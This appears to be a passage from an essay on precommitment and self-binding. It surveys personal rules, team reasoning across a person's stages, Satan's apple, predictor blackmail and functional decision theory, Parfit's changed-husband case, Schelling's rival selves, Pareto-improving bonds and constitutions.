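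*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) models why giving in today makes giving in tomorrow more likely. An agent who knew exactly how weak her will was would learn nothing from a lapse. But people in the model are unsure of their own willpower and can't accurately recall how strong an earlier temptation felt, so they judge themselves by what they remember doing. A dieter who eats the cake concludes that she is the kind of person who gives in, and her next self sees less point in trying.

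A personal rule of this kind removes no option, but it makes a lapse worse for the agent. In this it resembles Rachel's $1,000 forfeit, except that she loses confidence instead of money and nobody has to collect the penalty. Even Elster could accept such a rule, because the agent never chooses against her preferences.

The rule has to be clear enough that the agent can recognise a lapse. The essay *Precommitments* compares two women who object to paying for factory farming but not to meat as such. Jane avoids all animal products, while Mary decides case by case whether eating the meat would support the industry, and ends up calculating the effects of finishing a friend's steak at dinner. Mary's policy fits their shared values more exactly, but it gives her an excuse at every meal, and she can't easily tell a justified exception from a rationalisation.

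Bénabou and Tirole also find that rules can become too strict. If a person is so afraid of looking weak to herself that every decision becomes a test, she may work or save compulsively and enjoy nothing. They cite an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson in which about a quarter of people chose a prize such as a massage or fancy wine over cash of at least equal value. Those who chose the prize said they would have spent the cash on something sensible, like the rent. When the prize was grocery credit, 92% took the cash.

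In Bénabou and Tirole's model, external bonds also have a drawback. Someone whom others have always restrained has had no chance to learn that she can restrain herself, so she is less likely to try once the restraint is gone. Bénabou and Tirole knew of no study that had directly tested whether self-reputation is what makes rules work, although one experiment supported the related idea that people resist temptation because they fear giving in again.

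### Asking what "we" should do

Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* also keeps the separate stages of a person, but lets them reason as a team. Economists developed team reasoning for groups. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. A player who asks "What should I do?" can conclude only that she should match the other player, but if she asks "What should we do?", the answer is that both should choose high.

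Gold applies this to a student, Jo, who can study or rest on each of two days before an exam. Studying lowers her payoff that day by 3. Passing raises her payoff on the day of the exam by 10, and she passes only if she studies on both days. The payoff for Jo as a whole is the sum of her payoffs on the three days.

| | Studies on day 2 | Rests on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies on day 1 | 4 | −3 |
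| Rests on day 1 | −3 | 0 |

A stage of Jo that cares only about its own day will rest. A stage that identifies with the whole person wants the 4, but on day 1 it can't be sure the next stage will think the same way. If p is the probability that it will, studying has an expected value of 4p − 3(1 − p) and resting has a value of 0, so Jo should study on day 1 if p is more than 3/7. This matches the common experience that there's no point in starting a diet you expect to abandon.

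This result depends on the pass mark. In an earlier version, each day of study adds 5 to the exam result, so studying is worth the effort whatever Jo does on the other day, and she needs no confidence in her later self. However, the pass mark can also make team reasoning unnecessary. Gold elsewhere supposes that each stage cares about the others but gives its own day double weight. If Jo weighs her days this way and has studied on day 1, the pass mark will lead her to study on day 2 without team reasoning, because the 6 she loses by studying instead of resting is less than the 10 she gains from passing. The second stage would rest only if it gave its own day more than 3⅓ times the weight of the others.

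The stages of Jo jointly determine what happens, as the members of Garrabrant's football team do. Gold also gives the team an aim of its own, which a Cartesian frame doesn't contain, and uses this aim to explain how resolutions work. The philosopher Richard Holton holds that willpower is not reconsidering a resolution. But a stage that remembers making a resolution can infer that it conflicts with what she wants now, since otherwise she wouldn't have needed to make it. Gold replies that remembering the plan can prompt a stage to think as the whole person, and then she will want to carry out the plan even if she reconsiders it.

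Gold's theory covers what Jo should do once she has identified with the whole person. Gold leaves it to psychology to explain when that happens, and she doesn't claim that a stage is irrational if it thinks only of itself. There is some evidence on when people identify this way, since those who feel more connected to their future selves tend to be more patient.

### Satan's Apple

In all these cases the agent's preferences differ from one time to another, or the outcome depends on a scanner that reads her mind. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case with neither feature. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She can eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden.

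Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numerical values to the case. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, and the value of each piece to Eve equals its size. She loses 10 if she is expelled. Satan makes the offers faster and faster, finishing them all within two minutes.

| Pieces Eve takes | Value to Eve |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
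| Only the first | 0.5 |
| The first ten | about 0.999 |
| All except the first | −9.5 |
| All | −9 |

Taking the first piece makes her better off by 0.5 whatever else she does. If she takes finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and still gains from the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every other piece. If she is sure that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes the others, she should take each of them, and she ends up with −9.

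The problem depends on there being infinitely many pieces. If there were a thousand pieces and the penalty applied only to taking all of them, Eve would see at the last piece that she would lose the Garden by taking it, and would refuse. With infinitely many pieces, there is no last one at which to stop.

If Eve could bind herself at the start to take only the first million pieces, she would get almost the whole apple without being expelled. No number is best, since one more piece would always be slightly better, but any large number will do. An ordinary plan to stop at a million doesn't help her in the same way, because when she gets there, the next piece is still worth having and still can't get her expelled by itself.

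Arntzenius and colleagues therefore conclude that Eve can be perfectly rational and still ruin herself because she can't bind herself. Even a very strong will might not be enough. If her resolve had a one in ten million chance of failing at each later piece, independently of the others, she would be virtually certain to take infinitely many.

Meacham thinks this excuses the usual theory of rational choice too easily. Eve would be fine if she could bind herself, but that is a different situation from the one she is in. The excuse would be fair if no theory could help an Eve who can't bind herself, but some can. Meacham's example is cohesive decision theory, under which an agent should follow the complete strategy that looks best by her initial beliefs and desires. She then effectively does what she would have bound herself to do.

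This theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to. Whenever she is offered a piece, she has an excellent strategy of taking it and stopping later, so she could go on forever while doing something permissible at each step. Resolute choice does better because once Eve has settled on taking a million pieces, it requires her to refuse the next one.

### Blackmail by a predictor

Cohesive decision theory bases an agent's choice on what she would have committed to, whether or not she ever did. Cases in which other people can predict an agent's actions have drawn attention to a similar idea.

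Suppose a blackmailer has an embarrassing photograph and could demand $100 for keeping it private. Threatening his victim costs him a little, so he does it only if he predicts that she will pay. His predictions are right 99% of the time. If she refuses, he publishes, which is as bad for her as losing $1,000.

| Victim's policy | Chance of a threat | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 99% | $99 |
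| Never pay | 1% | $10 |

The victim would bind herself never to pay if she could do so before the blackmailer predicted her response. This gives her a first mover's advantage as long as his predictions are wrong less than one time in eleven. The advantage would vanish if he made threats regardless of how he expected her to respond. Once a threat has arrived, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000. An unbound victim who considers only the effects of her act will therefore pay, and a good predictor will expect her to.

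Gauthier's test still allows her to give in if a threat arrives by mistake, because keeping to her policy would then leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that she should refuse even without having bound herself. Under causal decision theory, the standard rival, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Under functional decision theory, she asks which output of her decision procedure would be best, wherever anyone runs that procedure. The blackmailer's model of her is in effect a second copy of the procedure. If the procedure outputs "refuse", the model refuses too, and the blackmailer usually makes no threat. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow functional decision theory don't need binding precommitments, because they act as they would ideally have committed to act.

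They apply this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If she is a causal decision theorist, she won't pay once she is in the city, because paying would then gain her nothing, so she can't honestly promise to pay. She loses $990,000 on average, compared with $10,990 for someone who will pay.

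A reader of *Precommitments* noted that functional decision theory solves the hitchhiker problem without precommitment in the usual sense. The essay's author replied that it does so because it gives an agent more power to precommit. The reader is right about the usual sense, since the hitchhiker could still walk away from the cash machine without paying.

Updateless decision theory, a closely related proposal, has the agent choose the policy that looked best before she learned anything about her situation. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks her for $100 if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, so paying can no longer earn her the $10,000. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

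### A theory of commitment or of choice?

Critics reply that such theories answer the wrong question. Everyone can agree that it would have been good to commit to refusing or paying, but the dispute is about what the agent should do now if she didn't.

The philosopher William MacAskill pressed this point with a case in which an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs her $100, while the left-hand box is free but visibly contains a bomb. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box. If it had predicted that she would take the left-hand box, it would have left that box empty. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, so taking the left-hand box is the better policy unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶. Under functional decision theory, she should therefore take the left-hand box, even though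 she will burn to death to save $100.

One response is to accept the critics' description. On this view, the theory describes a single general commitment that anyone would do well to make today: to act from now on in whatever way it would have been good to commit to beforehand. A person can make this commitment without claiming anything about what is rational in front of the bomb. Keeping it is more like loyalty to an earlier self, and whether a person could stay loyal even in that situation is a question for psychology.

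But a commitment made today can't influence a prediction made yesterday. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Meacham imagines that the predictor did this before the agent was born. A causal decision theorist then takes both boxes, however great her power to bind herself, because she can't use it in time. Functional decision theory still recommends leaving the $1,000, as if she were honouring a commitment that she could never have made.

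Yudkowsky and Soares want their theory to be a theory of choice because they argue that a good theory should recommend its own use. An agent who follows causal decision theory would choose to stop using it for future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists accept this and see nothing wrong with it. Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to results, since agents who follow their theory meet fewer blackmailers and more often find the box full in Newcomb's problem.

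How far the results support them depends on what the predictor responds to. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares theories by how well an agent would do if we could choose which theory she held. Her theory's influence on the prediction can range from determining it completely to having no effect, in which case taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. With the usual prizes, a theory that tells her to leave the $1,000 behind earns more on average if holding it raises the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A predictor who studies how the agent reasons could easily meet that threshold, but one who relied on her age or nationality might not.

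The bomb case is harder to answer by appealing to average outcomes. A defender can say that an agent who would take the left-hand box almost never finds a bomb in it, and that judging her only by the rare case when she does is like judging an insurance policy by a year without a fire. But the policyholder has already paid the premium, while the agent facing the bomb has paid nothing yet and can still take the other box for $100.

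## Whether the bound self is the same agent, and whose wishes count

Economists often judge a policy by whether people get what they would choose for themselves, a standard known as consumer sovereignty. Strotz doubted that this standard means anything when a person's choices conflict over time. If a man puts his money in an irrevocable trust and later tries to get it back, an economist who wants to respect his wishes has to decide which date's wishes to count. Strotz saw no way to decide, because he regarded the man at different dates as different individuals, like the brothers who take turns controlling the family estate, none of whom speaks for the whole family.

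This comparison treats two questions as one. The first is whether the later self is literally a different agent, as one brother is a different man from another. The second is whether the earlier self may overrule the later one. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. A parent may overrule a small child, although they are two people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If the general later orders a retreat, the troops should retreat, although the same man gave both orders.

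Strotz's reason for counting many individuals is also weak. He says that a man is a different person today because his discount function has shifted forward in time. But an exponential discounter's function shifts forward too, and she never disagrees with her earlier plans. By Strotz's standard she is as many individuals as anyone else, yet an economist can respect her wishes without choosing which date's wishes to count. The difficulty comes from disagreement between a person's wishes at different dates, however many individuals she is.

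### A promise to a husband who has changed

Parfit offers a better reason to think that one person can replace another within a single life. In his example, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he does lose them and asks her to revoke the document.

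The argument that she should refuse has three premises:

1. A person's survival consists in connections such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker.
2. The loss of the husband's ideals weakens these connections so much that a later self has replaced the young man.
3. Only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it.

It follows that the middle-aged husband can't release his wife from her promise. The person who could have done so no longer exists, much as if she had promised to look after the children of a friend who has since died.

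The wife needs the first two premises only because her husband is thinking clearly. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore his later begging because addiction clouds his judgement. Parfit says the same of Odysseus at the mast, so the crew can keep him tied up without supposing he has become someone else.

Many people would reject the first premise. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that the identity of a person, unlike that of a ship or a tree, has no degrees. On his view the husband is still fully the man she married, so he can release her. Parfit thinks a person is more like a nation. Historians can divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union, and no further fact settles whether it was really one country throughout. Similarly, Parfit accepts that the husband is the same person in the ordinary sense, but thinks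 this tells us little and that the wife describes her husband's life more accurately by dividing it in two.

An obvious objection to the second premise is that people could invent new selves whenever it suited them. A man who robbed a bank this morning might say that only his past self did it. Parfit replies that such a claim can be insincere, and others can recognise this, whereas the wife sincerely believes that the man she loved is gone. Beck (1989) raises a harder objection in *Parfit and the Russians*. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, projects and traits. His wife made her promise to the whole young man, so if connections come in degrees, the husband should still have some power to release her.

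Beck's main objection is that if promises attach to selves, as the third premise assumes, then one self can't commit another by its own promise. Parfit grants that this has some force. But the young man is trying to sign away land that his later self will inherit. A defender could reply that the document is a gift, and that gifts often affect people who had no say in them, as when a farmer gives away his farm and leaves his children without it. But the farmer owns the farm, while the young man doesn't yet own the estates, and he never will if a later self has replaced him by the time of the inheritance. So the more the later self is a different person, the less he can release the wife from her promise, but the less right the young man had to give away the land.

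The wife has changed too. Beck supposes that about twenty years have passed, which may be enough to make her a new self who never promised anything. If her husband's change of ideals is like a death, her marriage vow has presumably lapsed and she is his widow. Beck concludes that nobody who accepted Parfit's view could sincerely make a long-term promise.

Parfit claimed less in an earlier version of the argument, *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), where he said that his view of identity makes such moral claims more plausible but doesn't entail them. Someone who thinks that children inherit their parents' commitments could think the same of later selves. So even if the husband is a new self, what the young man did might still bind him.

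Elsewhere Parfit uses the distance between selves to limit what the earlier one may do. A boy who starts smoking, and hardly cares that he may suffer for it in fifty years, treats his future self much as he treats a stranger. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, since neither can vote or defend themselves against what people do now. He concludes that great imprudence is morally wrong and that others have a stronger case for preventing it, even by coercion. If the later self counts as another person, the earlier self has duties to him, and it isn't obvious that the earlier self also has authority over him.

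Garrabrant's theory can't help the wife decide. A husband who can't revoke the document alone is an additive subagent of one who can, whether or not he remains a socialist all his life.

### The earlier self or the self who acts

*Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) reports that behavioural economists usually side with the earliest self, to help people reach the goals they had before their self-control failed. Gul and Pesendorfer object that this makes a policymaker the guardian of selves who no longer exist. In a model, the earliest self is the one at time 0, but a real person who signs a contract today already has earlier selves, so coming first can't be what gives a self authority.

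Schelling reports a different ground, suggested by Elster, which is to treat the self that plans ahead as the authentic one. Typically only one of two rival selves plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which cares only about the present episode. This fits the smoker who throws out his cigarettes, but Schelling warns that the wrong self may act first. If the law enforced such bonds, Mr Hyde could oblige Dr Jekyll to keep a supply of the potion in the house. Hyde would then be the planner, and the bound Jekyll would be an additive subagent of a Jekyll who could throw the potion away. The subagent relation is the same whether Hyde or Jekyll deserves to win.

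Strotz's tentative proposal relies on impartiality. He would let a Mr Smith of the 1950s decide how to divide his spending between 1960 and 1970, provided the bond doesn't begin for a couple of years, because present bias doesn't distort a comparison between two future dates. He worried more about bonds that give immediate pleasure but harm a later self, as when a man sells himself into bondage. Impartiality is a reasonable test, and it would be equally reasonable if the Smith of 1970 were a stranger. But it covers only biases about time. The young Russian gained nothing for himself by giving away the land, yet his later self still disagreed with him.

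The opposite position is that the self acting at the time should decide. American law mostly followed this principle when Schelling wrote in 1982. A man could not authorise a weight-loss farm to hold him against his later wishes. He could agree to pay only if the staff kept him there, but they had to let him go when he asked. He could enlist in the army, which would hold him to his contract, but only because the army had its own interest in his staying.

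Schelling thought the law might have overlooked a real need, and imagined a voluntary register of people whom no bar may serve. He also saw good reasons for caution. A man who has arranged to pay a forfeit for smoking may learn that he is terminally ill and might as well smoke. Other people may force someone to bind himself. A Los Angeles judge offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to be sterilised. Schelling doubted that anyone could believe couples were choosing voluntarily if the law let them give up the right to divorce when they married.

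These are reasons to release people from some bonds, but they don't show that the self who acts is always right. Schelling's counterexample comes from an early film of *Moby Dick*. After the whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop, speaking clearly and knowing what will happen if they do, yet hardly anyone thinks they should have let him go. Calling Ahab at that moment an agent in his own right doesn't change this, since a drunk man asking for his car keys is also an agent, and his friends may refuse him.

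### No self with priority

At first Schelling thought Ahab was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors. Then he wondered what his thanks would prove. If someone hurts another man to save Schelling's life, Schelling's gratitude doesn't show that hurting the man was right. He also imagined recovering and hearing that his other leg needed the same treatment. He might then want to take back his thanks, in case the doctors took them as consent to treat the second leg.

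Someone who is not in pain is a poor judge of these cases. Schelling notices the same bias in his view of people who won't get up in the morning, because he writes only when he is awake, and the self who would rather stay in bed has no say.

Schelling supposes that a person handles ordinary changes of mood with something like a referee, who treats each momentary self fairly and makes sure there is dinner in the evening even though the person doesn't want it after breakfast, but that rival selves have no such referee. His hardest example is a patient who pleads at night to be allowed to die and is relieved at midday that nobody listened. The night self may be exaggerating a passing gloom, or the day self may have a short memory. Schelling thinks looking for the true self may be a mistake, since "both selves can be authentic." If both are, the patient's doctor has to deal fairly with two selves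 who need opposite things.

Treating the selves as separate does make a difference here. It changes the question from what the patient really wants to how to weigh one self's suffering against another's loss, but it doesn't answer the new question. Many economists think there is no way to compare one person's pain with another's pleasure, and Schelling concludes that he can't compare his own selves this way either. He favors the Ahab who wants to live, but admits that he is only taking sides.

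### When every self gains

Some commitments avoid the question of whose wishes count because they leave no self worse off. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Caliendo and Findley ask when every self would be better off under the first self's plan than if each were free to choose.

In one of their examples, a tree bears one fruit at every date except the last. Each date's self can eat the fruit unripe, worth 1, or leave it for the next self to eat ripe, worth 2. Each self gives every later date the same weight, 0.4, so it values waiting at only 0.8 and eats the fruit unripe. The self at time 0, before there is any fruit, wants all the others to wait. The table leaves out any pleasure the selves take in what they ate earlier.

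| | Everyone free | Everyone bound to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two dates: self at time 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Two dates: self at time 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Three dates: self at time 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Three dates: self at time 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Three dates: self at time 3 | 0 | 2 |

With two dates there is only one fruit, and the bond overrules the self at time 1 for the benefit of its successor. With three dates, the self at time 1 still loses 0.2 by waiting, but it gains 0.4 because the self at time 2 has to wait too. The bond then works like an agreement in which each self gives something up in return for the others doing the same. If the weight on the future is only 0.1, every self gains only when there are at least 11 dates. Caliendo and Findley prove that these thresholds hold however much the selves care about past pleasures. They find similar thresholds, between 4 and 9 dates, when a person divides a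 cake over time and the weight on the future is between 0.2 and 0.8.

This is the strongest case for the first self's plan, since it doesn't require anyone to rank the selves. It applies only to people who correctly foresee what their later selves will do, and it fails if each self cares only about its own date. The choice must also recur. Ulysses passes the Sirens once, and the Russian gives away his land once, so their later selves get nothing in return for being overruled.

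Even where the argument works, it doesn't show that the first self should have its way. Suppose there are four dates, and one possible bond lets the self at time 1 eat its fruit unripe but makes the later selves wait. Every self prefers this bond to being free. The self at time 1 values it at 2.6, the first self's plan at 2.4, and freedom at 1.8. Unanimity rules out leaving everyone free, but the selves could still disagree about which bond to adopt.

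The Pareto argument requires more than one point of view, because agreement does, but one woman's valuations at different times would fill the table as well as several people's would. Gul and Pesendorfer's time-consistent agent would not need the argument, because at every date she judges herself better off bound.

### Constitutions

A constitution can clearly bind people other than those who made it. Many writers have nevertheless described a constitution as a society's way of protecting itself from its own unwise decisions. *Ulysses Unbound* traces the comparison between personal and political self-binding back to Spinoza, who pointed out that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws.

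Elster once took the comparison between a society and an individual more seriously, but he came to think it can be very misleading, partly because of Seip's remark about binding others. A majority that expects to lose the next election, for example, may write rules to restrain its successors. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster (2009) asks whether even a legislature that writes a constitution for itself is really binding itself, or is using the constitution to bind others and gain more freedom of action.

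The passage of time further weakens the comparison. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people today, and why a minority of them should be able to block amendments. Ulysses chose to be tied up and could expect to be grateful once the ship had passed the island. The people who ratified the American constitution are all dead, and those it binds today had no part in ratifying it.

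*Constitutions and Constitutionalism* also points out that a people, unlike Ulysses before he was tied up, can't make decisions until it has a rule for turning many opinions into one decision. It can't have chosen its first such rule by using that rule. In Garrabrant's terms, it is unclear what the larger agent would be before there is any constitution.

Citizens whose constitution bars them from abolishing elections are an additive subagent of the same citizens with that option restored. This would be true even if a foreign conqueror had written the constitution and nobody in the country had agreed to it.
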